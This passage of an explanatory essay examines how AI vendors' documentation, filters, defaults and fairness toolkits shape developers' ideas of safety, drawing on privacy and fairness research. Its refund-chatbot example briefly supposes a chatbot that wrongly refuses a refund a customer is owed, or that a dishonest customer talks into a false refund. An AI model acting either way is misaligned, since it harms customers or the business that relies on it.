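# How vendor documentation shapes what developers believe makes an AI system safe

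## What vendor documentation is and how it could shape beliefs about safety

Vendor documentation is the guides, reference pages, toolkits, templates and stated default settings that a company publishes for people who build on its product. AI vendors' documentation has many readers because a large share of the organisations that ship AI products did not train the underlying model. Training a model from scratch takes more money and expertise than it once did, and *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi et al., 2025) describes a shift towards pre-trained models. The programmers who adapt these models may know little about AI safety beforehand, and they learn some of what they know from the vendor.

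One worry is that vendor documentation teaches developers too narrow a view of safety. Vendors offer ready-made filters for offensive text, and developers may come to think that safety means switching them on. The opposite view is that many developers would do nothing about safety without the filters. Deciding between these views requires evidence about what the documents contain, what developers believe and do, and how the finished products behave.

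### A refund chatbot

Suppose an online shoe shop wants a chatbot to handle refunds. A model vendor has trained a language model and sells access to it through an API, which lets the shop's software send text to the model and get text back. The shop's two programmers are downstream developers because they build an application on a model made by another organisation. The customer who wants her money back is the end user. The chatbot reads her message, looks up the order and can issue a refund through the payment system.

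The chatbot might insult her or reveal another customer's address. It might promise a refund that the shop's policy forbids, or refuse one she is owed. A dishonest customer might talk it into refunding him for shoes he never returned.

A content filter deals with the insult, but not with whether the shop owed the refund. It is a classifier, separate from the model, that scores a user's message or a model's reply for listed kinds of harmful content and may block it. Microsoft grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm by severity, while Google's *Safety settings* page describes filters that block according to the probability that content is unsafe. Google illustrates the difference by noting that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability score than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might think the second one worse.

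A guardrail is any check placed around a model at run time, such as a content filter, a limit on the topics the chatbot may discuss, or a rule that it may not pay out more than $100 without a member of staff. Microsoft uses the word more narrowly, for a named collection of controls that each specify a risk to detect, a point at which to look for it and a response. Its list of twelve risks includes offensive content, attempts to trick the model, protected text and code, personal information and, in preview, an agent (a model that can act through other software) straying from its task. For agents, the controls can also scan what the model proposes to send to a tool such as the shop's payment system. The list has no entry for a spending limit, so the shop would have to write the $100 rule itself.

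Filters and Microsoft's controls are both packaged safety features, meaning ones that a developer can switch on or call in code. Vendors also give advice that developers must work out how to follow. Google does both in one paragraph of its safety guidance for the Gemini API, where it mentions the built-in filters and then tells application owners that they are responsible for knowing their users and the harms their application may cause. A developer can set a filter with a few lines of code, but working out the potential harms of a refund chatbot could take weeks, with no clear signal that the work is complete.

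The last two kinds of vendor documentation are toolkits and documentation templates. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) describes toolkits as curated collections of tools and materials. The toolkits covered here support responsible AI (RAI), the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. A documentation template is a standard form for describing a model or dataset, such as a model card or a datasheet. Google presents model, data and system cards as a means of transparency and as guidance for downstream developers on responsible use.

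### Five routes from a document to a belief

Vendor documentation could shape what developers believe makes an AI system safe, even though they don't read it for that purpose, because it supplies vocabulary, makes some safety measures easier than others, sets defaults, assigns responsibility and determines what goes on record.

Vendor documentation could shape beliefs about safety through its vocabulary. Google's guidance defines safety as a language model's ability to avoid harming its users, and gives toxic language and stereotypes as examples. The definition is fairly broad and covers a customer who is wrongly denied an $80 refund, but the examples are much narrower. A programmer who remembers only the examples will file the refund error under "bugs" and test for safety by sending the chatbot abusive messages. Wong and colleagues argue that toolkits help to form the "professional vision"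 of people who work on AI ethics, which is Goodwin's term for the way of seeing that members of a trade share.

The ease of a safety measure affects developers' effort before it affects their ideas. In the sample code on Google's settings page, a stricter hate speech filter takes one entry, with a category and a threshold. Deciding who in the shop may waive the returns deadline takes a conversation with whoever runs the accounts, which no sample code can replace. Wong and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 27 AI ethics toolkits. Many called for a wide range of people to take part but offered mainly technical steps for individual technical staff, with little on how to involve anyone else. Wong and colleagues also warn that a toolkit may give the impression that it contains every tool needed for a complex problem. However, they analysed only the toolkits and did not measure what users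 came to believe.

A default can shape belief if people read it as advice. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* gives three reasons defaults work: people take them as an endorsement, keeping them is easier than switching, and people dislike giving up what they already have. The authors' analysis of past studies only partly supported this account. The distinction is still useful because ease can keep a setting in place without changing anyone's mind, while endorsement works by changing what people believe. Microsoft and Google both endorse their defaults. Microsoft turns its main text filters on at medium severity and says that its default policies provide "a responsible experience by default". Google leaves its adjustable filters off for recent models, citing "the model's inherent safety". The shop's programmers might learn from Microsoft that safety is a filter,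 or from Google that it is already built into the model, and in either case they could conclude that they have nothing left to do.

Vendors also document who is responsible for what. Microsoft divides an AI application into three layers and generally assigns security duties to whoever performs the task, so the division depends on the type of deployment. CoSAI, an industry coalition, tries to identify who is accountable across AI systems in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). Dividing responsibility can broaden a developer's idea of the job if they conclude that the vendor looks after only the model and the shop must look after everything the model touches. It can also narrow that idea if the programmers conclude that safety is the vendor's job and they only need to make refunds work. A document written only for programmers may never reach the manager who wrote the returns policy.

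Templates affect beliefs later, when someone else takes over the chatbot. If the form has a box for toxicity scores and none for wrongly paid refunds, the shop will end up with a record of toxicity scores, which the next programmer may take for a full account of the product's safety. Google's sample safety policies for developers similarly focus on categories of content, with rules such as a ban on generating instructions for illegal or deceptive activities. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) gives a more hopeful account, listing four ways documentation could help: informing downstream users, prompting ethical reflection, helping colleagues communicate about risk, and improving development and governance in general. It also acknowledges that empirical evidence directly linking documentation to better governance is limited.

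### The narrowing claim and its rival

The narrowing claim is that packaged safety features lead developers to think of safety as mainly content filtering. This causal claim means that a developer who has worked with such features has a narrower idea of safety than they would have had without them.

The hypothesis would gain support if the shop's programmers, when asked an open question about what could make their chatbot unsafe, named little besides offensive replies, while similar programmers who had never used a packaged filter gave longer lists. It would gain more support if the shop's programmers had planned a spending limit and dropped it once the filter was running. It would lose support if people who use filters named just as many other hazards, or if narrow ideas of safety were equally common among people who had never seen a filter. It would also lose support if the programmers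 used the time they saved on filtering to work on the spending limit.

Some findings that look relevant are only weak evidence of what developers believe. A guide that devotes most of its pages to filters shows what the vendor chose to write. A product whose only protection is a filter may come from a programmer who knew it needed more but had a deadline to meet.

The rival view is that default safety features help because some developers would otherwise do nothing about safety. Even if the shop's programmers had no such plans, a filter that runs by default would still stop some of the insults. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, call lower barriers to technical safety measures a potentially powerful lever, alongside regulation. They also insist that safety belongs to the whole system at least as much as to the model, so people can support these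 tools without having a narrow idea of safety. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, report from a review of 161 studies that practitioners widely praise toolkits for sparing them the work of building everything from scratch. They also report that practitioners sometimes misuse the tools or trust outputs they do not understand, which lends some support to the other side.

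The best analogue for the rival view comes from web security. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner examined nine versions of one web application, each built in 30 hours by a different professional team. The teams used different frameworks, the prefabricated code on which programmers build websites. Finifter and Wagner graded each framework's protection against a given flaw as always on, opt-out, opt-in or manual, meaning that the programmer must call it every time it is needed. All seven teams whose framework could manage login sessions automatically had secure sessions, and the two teams without that support did not. Manual protection did poorly. In 30 of the 91 vulnerabilities, the team had correctly used the right manual defence elsewhere in the program but missed it in that spot. Because they had nine programs and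 ran 19 statistical tests, Finifter and Wagner call even their strongest results suggestive.

Two details in that study limit the rival view. Several teams left an opt-in feature for storing passwords securely unused, so a feature that is off by default may not raise the minimum level of security. Finifter and Wagner also knew of no framework with automatic protection against authorisation bypass, in which a user gains access to something they have no right to, because preventing it requires a correct policy about who may do what. The refund chatbot's most expensive mistakes are similar. A vendor can detect a slur without knowing anything about the shop, but it cannot know that sale items are non-returnable after 14 days unless someone tells it.

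Both views can be true. A default filter could make careless developers' products safer while making careful developers less vigilant. The net effect would then depend on how many developers of each kind there are and which harms hurt their customers most.

### What the evidence has to connect

Vendor documentation can make a chatbot safer or less safe only if it changes what the programmers believe and those beliefs change what they build and test. Those changes must then affect deployment quality, meaning how well the shipped product avoids harm and failure in use.

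Any link between documentation and safety can fail. According to *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, many practitioners skim the existing documentation and then ask for clarification in a meeting. Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness of responsible AI, the knowledge needed to act on it, and attitudes, meaning how much people value it relative to speed or accuracy. A programmer can be aware of responsible AI without knowing how to act on it or giving it much weight. Practice can also fail, as when a team switches on a filter that misses much of what matters.

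A document can also change practice without any visible change in belief. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave 54 Android developers, most of them students, four programming tasks and restricted them to different sources of information. People confined to the official documentation produced 21 working solutions, of which 18 (85.7%) were secure. Those confined to the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow produced 35, of which 18 (51.4%) were secure. The official documentation also made the work harder, with 40% of tasks solved against 67% for Stack Overflow. Yet Acar and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how often people thought about security, measured either by remarks during the task or by answers afterwards, so a change in code is weak evidence of a change in belief.

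Research methods differ in which links they can test, and interviews give the most direct evidence of belief. Gao and colleagues let their 16 interviewees state safety concerns in their own words, because a supplied definition could have biased the answers, and stepped in only when someone strayed far from the subject, for instance to carbon emissions. Interviews cannot easily show that a particular document produced a belief, or that the belief guided anyone's work. Acar and colleagues' participants mentioned security aloud in 21% of tasks, but when asked afterwards, they said they had considered it in 60%. Some may have thought about it silently, but being asked probably explains part of the difference.

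Surveys reach more people but make this problem worse, because a list of options gives respondents terms they might not have used themselves. Someone who ticks "data leakage" may not have thought of it before seeing it on the list. Gao and colleagues took the questions for their survey of 86 practitioners from the earlier interviews, which at least keeps the wording close to what developers had volunteered.

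Experiments are the best way to establish cause, because the researcher decides who reads what. They can test whether a document changes developers' beliefs and whether those beliefs change practice, but Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among their 161 studies. Experiments also provide weak evidence about deployment. Acar and colleagues' participants, for example, had 20 to 30 minutes per task, and no customers used what they produced.

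Code studies look at what developers shipped. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million Android apps and found security-related snippets from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of them. Of those apps, 97.9% contained at least one insecure snippet. This is strong evidence that developers copy published examples into products, but it doesn't show whether they thought the code was safe, never considered the question, or knew it was insecure and were in a hurry. An insecure snippet is also a weakness that may never hurt anyone.

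Incident records start from the harm, and comparing them with developers' concerns can expose hazards that developers overlook. Gao and colleagues made this comparison using 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures. Such records cannot give a failure rate, because products that work generate no reports, and they seldom show what the developer had read or believed. They also miss small harms, because someone like a customer wrongly refused $40 will probably complain only to the shop or not at all.

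## How mobile platforms taught app developers what privacy means

Researchers have studied the effect of vendor documentation on developers most directly in mobile app privacy. Apple and Google each run a phone operating system and an app store, and developers who want to reach phone users must deal with the rules, reference pages and settings they publish. Many app developers knew little about good privacy practice when they started. The two companies ran their stores differently, so researchers could compare what each company's developers took privacy to mean.

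### Two forums and two definitions

In *Platform privacies*, Greene and Shilton (2018) analysed discussions of privacy on two large developer forums, one for iOS and one for Android. Like Apple's guidance, the iOS developers largely defined privacy as notifying users that an app collects data and getting their consent. The Android developers thought of privacy as a set of defensive features that a developer builds against threats ranging from nosy friends to Google itself.

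In *Linking Platforms, Practices, and Developer Ethics*, Shilton and Greene (2017) studied what prompted app developers to discuss privacy on two online forums. They searched for the word "privacy" and kept threads in which at least two replies discussed it. On the iOS forum, iPhoneDevSDK, they found 155 threads from 2009 to 2015. The Android forum, XDA, was much larger, so they took every third of 485 results. They then labelled recurring themes and identified where a work task, such as submitting an app, had started a discussion of privacy.

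Privacy discussions on the iOS forum were most often triggered by Apple's approval process, which every app must pass before it enters the store. Apple opened the store in 2008 but published its first review guidelines only in September 2010. Threads about privacy peaked in 2011, and most of that year's threads tried to interpret the new guidelines. Developers had already been asking why Apple rejected their apps. Apple turned down a small French company's app for recording outgoing calls, although the store already carried a similar one. A forum regular replied that the company should have known better. In Social Media Collective's *How do mobile devs make privacy work?*, Greene calls the result an "invisible fence", with developers constantly helping each other work out what Apple means by privacy.

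Google had no comparable review. Its developer agreement disclaimed any obligation to monitor products, though Google kept the right to remove them. On XDA, privacy came up most often when developers promoted apps with privacy features. It also came up when users objected to an app's permissions, which give it access to data such as contacts or location. One parent asked why a children's painting app needed GPS coordinates, and the developer released a version without the unnecessary permissions.

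The 2011 peak is good evidence that Apple's guidelines got developers talking about privacy. It is weaker evidence that they changed what developers believed, since developers who need Apple's approval will ask about its rules whatever they privately think. The forums also attracted different people, and XDA was full of hobbyists who modified their phones' operating systems and who might see privacy as self-defence under any store's rules. Shilton and Greene found that developers on both platforms gave similar reasons for caring about privacy, including moral ones. When a newcomer to the iOS forum asked how to film users without their knowledge, experienced members objected that it was wrong and that Apple was unlikely to approve it.

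In a test that Shilton and Greene cite, 49% of Android apps shared personally identifying information, compared with 25% of iOS apps. Apple's guidance, its power to reject apps, and the tighter technical limits of iOS may all have contributed to the gap, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Searching for the word "privacy" also misses developers who handle personal data without thinking about privacy. Li, Louie and colleagues (2020), in *How Developers Talk About Personal Data*, instead searched Reddit's Android developer forum for kinds of personal data and analysed 207 threads containing 4,772 posts. Only about 20% of the threads touched on privacy. Developers rarely raised it while working on a particular app, even when they described sending data to third parties. They discussed it actively when the operating system, a store policy or a law imposed a new restriction, and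 they often complained that compliance was burdensome and brought them little benefit. On this forum, where most respondents to a moderators' survey called themselves professionals, Android developers behaved more like the iOS developers than like the hobbyists on XDA.

### What developers asked, and who answered

Questions on Stack Overflow show how developers respond when a platform's requirement interrupts their work. Tahaei, Vaniea and Saphra (2020), in *Understanding Privacy-Related Questions on Stack Overflow*, collected 1,733 questions with "privacy" in the title or tags. They used software to sort them all into topics. They also read a random sample of 315 and analysed the 294 that were clear and on topic.

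In 136 of the 294 questions (46%), the asker was responding to a platform. Google, for instance, required a link to a privacy policy from any app that used sensitive permissions. Laws prompted only five questions (2%). The largest group, 144 questions (49%), covered personal concerns and the demands of clients or employers. It also included questions that came with no stated reason, so the platforms' actual share could be higher.

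Developers learned facts about their own apps from some of these requirements. Several askers mistakenly believed that they collected no sensitive data until a store warning showed them that an advertising library in their app was using sensitive permissions. The platform defined "sensitive" more broadly than they did.

The same study also contains the closest parallel to the narrowing claim about content filters. Tahaei and colleagues noticed that developers often equated privacy with permissions, and they suggest, but did not test, that platforms encourage this with phrases such as "privacy permissions". Permissions control which data an app can reach, but they don't settle whether the app should keep the data for ten years or sell it. Many developers who asked questions had broader concerns, though. 71 questions (24%) came from people who wanted to do things like collect less data or mask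 personal details, while 18 (6%) came from people who ignored such principles, often by looking for ways around a protection.

Developers often got the platforms' guidance second-hand. Of 130 accepted answers, 36 (28%) linked to official documentation, while 76 (58%) relied on the answerer's own knowledge. Tahaei and colleagues call the result "shadow documentation", in which other developers translate policies and legal language into advice on a specific case. The advice covers a limited range of topics. *Understanding Privacy-Related Advice on Stack Overflow*, a later analysis of 119 accepted answers, found that most of the 148 pieces of advice concerned complying with regulations and keeping data confidential.

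### Ad networks and the question of who is responsible

Many free apps make money through an ad network, a company that supplies adverts and the code to display them. In *Developers Are Responsible*, Tahaei and Vaniea (2021) examined what four networks told developers about privacy. In August 2020, a privacy researcher and a senior Android developer spent 15.5 hours working through the guidance from Google AdMob, Amazon, Facebook and Twitter's MoPub as if adding adverts to an app.

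Most of the privacy information concerned legal compliance, which the networks presented as the developer's responsibility. Amazon told developers to determine what California's privacy law meant for them, but gave little guidance on how. Its sample code for that law used an example value meaning "not applicable" and switched location tracking on. When the reviewers tried to limit adverts to milder content in Google's dashboard, a red box appeared with an estimate that revenue would fall by 31% to 64%. The defaults mostly favoured data collection and personalised adverts, though MoPub blocked a few categories, such as spyware and hate content, from the start. Facebook's two main setup guides contained no privacy information. The Android developer thought it unrealistic to expect people to meet requirements hidden in sub-pages or labelled "optional".

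Two reviewers can establish what the guidance contained, but not what its readers believed. Tahaei, Ramokapane and colleagues (2022) studied developers' beliefs more directly in *Charting App Developers' Journey Through Privacy Regulation Features in Ad Networks*, by asking 11 developers to think aloud while they used the privacy settings of three networks. The networks made developers responsible for compliance, but the developers thought the networks were responsible. The sample is small, but the result shows that a company can assign a duty in its documentation without persuading developers that the duty is theirs.

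### An experiment with six wordings

*Deciding on Personalized Ads* (Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea, 2021) tested whether a platform's words cause developers to choose differently, which forum studies cannot show. The randomised experiment involved 400 people with app-development experience, 328 from the survey site Prolific and 72 from GitHub. Participants imagined being shareholders in a small software company and set up adverts for two apps, a game and a personal finance manager. A tool from an invented ad network, Acme, offered them personalised adverts, which use data about the user's behaviour, or non-personalised ones. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of six wordings of that choice.

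| Wording | Labels for personalised and non-personalised adverts | Chose non-personalised | Odds ratio against neutral wording (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Personalised / non-personalised | 31% | 1 (baseline) |
| Data processing | Unrestricted / restricted data processing | 51% | 3.45 (1.32–8.98) |
| Notice to users | "Personalised" / "non-personalised" tag displayed to users | 39% | 1.38 (0.54–3.50) |
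| Privacy | Lower / higher user privacy | 69% | 11.06 (3.97–30.75) |
| Revenue | Higher / lower revenue | 25% | 0.50 (0.19–1.33) |
| Privacy against revenue | Higher revenue / higher user privacy | 45% | 2.48 (0.97–6.35) |

The share of participants who chose non-personalised adverts rose from 31% to 69% when they saw the privacy wording, so they were about 2.2 times as likely to choose them. Tahaei and colleagues write that these participants were 11.06 times more likely to do so, but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities.

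The odds of a choice are the probability of making it divided by the probability of not making it. The odds were 31 to 69, or 0.45, under the neutral wording and 69 to 31, or 2.2, under the privacy wording. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 5.

The published figure is higher than 5 because it comes from a statistical model that estimates how much the wording would change the odds for a given person. The model adjusts for characteristics such as years of experience and for each person's own leaning towards one kind of advert. Someone with a 31% chance of choosing non-personalised adverts under the neutral wording would have an 83% chance under the privacy wording. Someone at 5% would rise to 37%, and someone at 90% would rise to 99%. Because people with strong leanings in either direction move less, the change across the whole group is smaller than 11.06 suggests.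 The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 4 to 31, but even the low end is a substantial effect.

The data-processing wording had a weaker effect than the privacy wording. It described nearly the same use of data but didn't state what that use meant for privacy, and Tahaei and colleagues suggest that developers who saw it had to work out the consequences for themselves. The revenue wording made no significant difference, perhaps because developers were already thinking about money. Of the 66 people who saw the neutral wording, 32 gave revenue as a reason for their choice.

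Participants' explanations are the experiment's closest measure of belief. Of the 67 people who saw the privacy wording, 48 mentioned privacy in their reasons, compared with 13 of the 66 who saw the neutral wording. The privacy wording may have made people consider something they would otherwise have missed, or they may have repeated a word they had just read. The experiment did not test whether the concern lasted until their next project.

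The apps were hypothetical and nobody stood to lose any income, so the effect on real products might be smaller. However, Tahaei and colleagues cite earlier research in which privacy nudges in Google Play reduced the number of permissions that developers requested. Their own participants were also willing to use what a vendor provided. When asked how they would get users' consent for personalised adverts, 32% chose the form supplied by the fictional company Acme.

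### Willing developers and weak enforcement

Two studies from 2026 suggest that many developers would accept more help or more rules. For *Uncovering Relationships between Android Developers, User Privacy, and Developer Willingness*, Berke, Tuncay and colleagues (2026) surveyed 246 Android developers about fingerprinting, in which an app identifies a phone from its combination of technical characteristics. The researchers, who work at Google, described a hypothetical rule that would make developers declare why they use functions that can be used for fingerprinting. About 48% wanted the declaration to be optional, with rewards for making it, 41.5% wanted it to be required, and 10.6% opposed the rule.

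Developers whose apps used fingerprinting were more supportive of the rule than other developers. Berke and colleagues describe them as more than six times as likely to support it, but this is another odds ratio (6.48, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 25). Only 26 people opposed the rule, so more than 80% of the developers who did not use fingerprinting must have supported it, and six times that rate would exceed 100%. The direction of the result is still surprising. The researchers suggest that developers who use fingerprinting may understand the harm best but fear losing out to competitors if they alone stop using it.

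Akgul and Mazurek (2026), in *Nudging Developers Toward Privacy*, gave 42 developers personalised reports on what users had written about privacy in reviews of their apps. Such reports are more specific than any general guide. Thirty-two of the developers found at least one section useful, and 29 said they were now more inclined to act, for example by changing a feature or explaining their data practices better. However, both 2026 studies measured what developers said they wanted or intended, which can differ widely from what they ship, as with the developers who use fingerprinting but support a rule against it.

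Berke and colleagues' respondents worried most often that other developers would lie in their declarations or that Google would enforce the rule badly. They had reason to worry, since apps continue to track users by fingerprinting even though Apple forbids it. Apple also requires developers to describe their data practices in privacy labels, but *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) notes that Apple does not verify the labels when it approves an app, which contributes to underreporting. Google's equivalent form has some checks. Developers in *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) said that Google or their own company's reviewers might point out inaccuracies after they submitted the form.

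### What carries over to AI safety

Apple's influence on developers' idea of privacy depended heavily on its power to reject their apps. Many model vendors never review the products developers build on their models. The programmers of a refund chatbot could misunderstand their vendor's safety guide, or never open it, and still launch on schedule. The iOS forum is therefore a poor predictor of how much attention developers will give a vendor's safety advice. Ad networks are a closer match, because they too supply a component, publish guidance and leave the developer responsible for the result. Developers who used ad networks struggled to understand the guidance and disagreed about whose job compliance was.

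The effect of wording is more likely to carry over, because the Acme experiment involved no reviewer and no threat of rejection. If a model vendor labelled the settings of a content filter "lower user safety" and "higher user safety", more developers would probably choose the stricter setting. Users would be better protected, as the rival view predicts, but the labels could also narrow developers' idea of safety by tying the word to the filter, much as the term "privacy permissions" may have tied "privacy" to permissions.

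A platform can also protect privacy more easily than a model vendor can prevent many AI failures. When an app asks for a phone's location, the request goes through the operating system, so Apple or Google can detect it, demand a reason and show the user a prompt. When a chatbot wrongly refuses a refund, there is no similar request for the model vendor to detect. Even if the vendor reviewed every product, as Apple does, it would need the shop's returns policy to recognize the mistake.

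## Fairness toolkits and checklists inside companies

Mobile developers often equated privacy with permissions, the part of privacy that a phone platform can turn into a setting. Companies that build AI have a similar shortcut for fairness. IBM, Microsoft and Google have published free software that measures how differently a model treats groups of people, and programmers can run it with a few lines of code. Researchers have watched people use these fairness toolkits, which provides direct evidence of how a packaged measure affects people's understanding of the problem.

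Deng and colleagues' August 2026 review of 161 studies is the broadest, covering responsible AI in industry as a whole. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword and followed citations until they found nothing new. They accepted only peer-reviewed studies involving people who work on AI in industry, which excluded papers that only presented a new tool. Two of the reviewers annotated the studies, and the whole team identified the common themes.

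Most of this evidence comes from practitioners describing their own work. Of the studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 people on average, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people as they work, making it almost as rare as controlled experiments. Participants were mostly Western. Deng and colleagues give the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one passage and 38% in another. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia.

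Awareness of responsible AI has risen. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, while more recent participants usually had. Some of this change could come from interviewing different people, but Vaast questioned the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Toolkit use has also risen. Before 2022, researchers often had to introduce participants to the toolkits, but since 2023 many participants have already been using them to audit products.

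More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that even people responsible for this work often lacked the necessary training, and more than 120 reported that companies put product development first. More than 100 reported that guidance was too abstract to apply to a particular product. Deng and colleagues add that existing tools concentrate on a model's outputs and give little help with earlier choices, such as what the model should predict and which data to use. Content filters also focus on outputs and give little help with those choices.

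The review is not independent of the other studies in this section. Deng and Balayn each led one of the toolkit studies, and two other reviewers co-wrote the checklist studies. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, where Fairlearn, one of the main toolkits, began. Most of the 161 studies concern models that predict or classify, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI.

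### What a fairness toolkit calculates

A fairness toolkit contains metrics, which measure how differently a model treats two groups, and mitigation algorithms, which change the data or the model to reduce that difference. The developer chooses the metric, and that choice can determine whether the model appears fair.

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on 200 loan applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 people would repay a loan, and in group B, 40 would.

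| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved | 50 | 50 |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 80% | 60% |

Disparate impact is the approval rate in one group divided by the approval rate in the other. The model approves 50% of each group, so it scores 1, which is perfect. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. The model approves 48 of 60 such people in group A (80%) and 24 of 40 in group B (60%). It fails this second test by 20 percentage points, and a creditworthy person in group B is twice as likely to be refused as one in group A.

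A perfectly accurate model would reverse the results. It would approve only the 60 people in group A and the 40 in group B who would repay. Equal opportunity would then hold exactly, but disparate impact would be 40% divided by 60%, or 0.67. Software cannot calculate whether that is unfair, because the answer depends on why fewer people in group B can repay and whether the bank ought to do something about it. The row of people who would repay is also partly guesswork, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Neither metric would show whether the bank charges everyone a ruinous rate of interest.

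IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit contains more than 70 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms. IBM recommends it only for problems in which a model allocates something or assesses risk and the developer knows which characteristics need protection. A chatbot's replies are harder to score because they don't divide neatly into approvals and refusals. According to Deng and colleagues' review, practitioners struggle even to define a fair output for generative AI.

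### How toolkit makers picture the work

Wong and colleagues found that AI ethics toolkits call for wide participation but mainly support technical staff. They tried to choose toolkits that people use. In May and June 2021 they searched Google as a practitioner might, with phrases such as "AI fairness toolkit", and collected more examples from recent papers. They found 57 candidates and dropped those that showed little sign of use, those meant for classrooms, and those that offered information but no tasks to carry out. They also selected for variety, which left 27 toolkits, 16 of them produced by technology companies.

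The three researchers first coded each toolkit by source, audience and purpose. They then divided the 27 toolkits among themselves and picked out passages on values, the people involved, the work required and the organisation where it would happen. Together, they sorted these passages into themes.

The toolkits offered little help to employees who met resistance at work. IDEO, a design firm, tells team members in its AI ethics cards that anyone should feel able to raise a "Pause flag" when a feature does not feel human-centred, but a junior designer who does so may face pressure from a manager to meet a launch date. Wong and colleagues found only one toolkit, Design Ethically, with resources to help employees organise and gain some power over such decisions. Microsoft recommends collaboration for an exercise in its Harms Modeling toolkit, but it lists only collaborators who help build the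 technology and omits the people it might hurt.

Some toolkit makers admit the limits of their metrics more openly than others. IBM warns AIF360's users that its metrics do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations. The Bias Report, an automated audit, rates a model as fair if it passes every metric. Audit-AI's makers based its tests on guidelines for US employers, so the tests may not suit a lender or a hospital abroad.

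Wong and colleagues say that their earlier work led them to look for gaps between what companies say about ethics and what they do, so another team might have read the same toolkits more generously. Their analysis still shows that a programmer who learned about fairness only from these toolkits would mostly see it presented as a technical task.

### Running every metric

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, came close to testing the narrowing claim for fairness. They interviewed 30 practitioners as they worked through the development of a healthcare model. Twenty had experience with Fairlearn or AIF360, and the other ten had no practical experience of fairness metrics. Those ten first considered how to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They then took a tutorial on one of the toolkits and considered a similar task,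 predicting how heavily people would use medical services. This let the researchers compare how the ten worked before and after learning about a toolkit.

Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards, they discussed how the model's predictions might be unfair, weighed metrics against each other and against accuracy, and looked for ways to reduce the disparities. One said the experience had made them realise that "there's bias everywhere". The toolkits seem to have broadened the newcomers' idea of what could go wrong, as the rival view predicts.

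Many participants stopped there, however. Six of the ten newcomers, four of nine people with more experience and two of eleven with a lot of experience took the toolkit at face value. They ran every available metric without considering what it meant or whether it suited the task, and declared the model satisfactory once certain values, often picked arbitrarily, looked good enough. Someone who worked this way at the bank could settle on disparate impact, see a perfect score and never ask why the bank kept refusing creditworthy people in group B. One participant complained that fairness for many companies is "just a small checkbox". More than half of the experienced participants had similar worries about toolkits.

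Balayn and colleagues also looked at harms that fairness metrics do not measure, such as poor working conditions for data labelers, the energy that models consume, and systems that nobody should build. If toolkits narrow people's thinking, the people who use them should be less concerned about these harms. Balayn and colleagues saw no evidence that toolkits made people more or less concerned, although a small study could easily miss a modest effect.

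The comparison also lacked a group that did both tasks without a tutorial in between, so some of the change could come from practice or from spending an hour answering questions about harms. One newcomer said that the conversation had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had. The participants were unpaid volunteers, many of whom wanted to learn about algorithmic harms, and less interested colleagues might be quicker to tick the box.

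Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) found in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* that a toolkit can also change the question a developer tries to answer. They asked 11 practitioners to build a model that would help teachers decide which pupils needed tutoring, using about 650 records from Portuguese secondary schools. All 11 had dealt with fairness problems at work, but none had used a toolkit. The practitioners spent about half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AIF360, then tried to apply one of them while thinking aloud.

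Seven participants first set up their models to predict a number, such as a grade. Five of them switched to models that sort people into categories, which both toolkits support better. The switch could matter to a pupil, because a predicted grade shows who is struggling most, while a label such as "needs help" covers both a pupil who just missed the cut-off and one who is failing every subject. Only two participants objected to letting the toolkit determine the type of model. Most copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason through what their choice of metric or sensitive characteristic implied.

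Another common mistake probably did not come from the toolkits. Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive characteristic, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such characteristics. This often fails because other data can reveal the same information, as a postcode can hint at ethnicity, but none of the seven considered this. Deng and colleagues saw the mistake while participants were exploring the data, which they had begun before opening either toolkit. The timing suggests that participants already held a narrow idea of fairness, which is evidence against the claim that packaged tools create it.

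The toolkits could have corrected that idea, since many people go to them to learn. In an accompanying survey of people in industry, 32 of 39 respondents said they would explore a toolkit to learn more about fairness concepts, and 27 said they would do so to learn how people typically deal with fairness problems. A tutorial from IBM or Microsoft may therefore be a reader's first introduction to fairness, even if the company meant only to show how the code works.

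### Checklists that start a discussion

A checklist seems even more likely than a toolkit to encourage box-ticking. In aviation, aircraft manufacturers often wrote the checklists, airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures, and pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, sometimes with catastrophic results. Structural engineers instead use checklists to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, including ones that nobody could have listed in advance.

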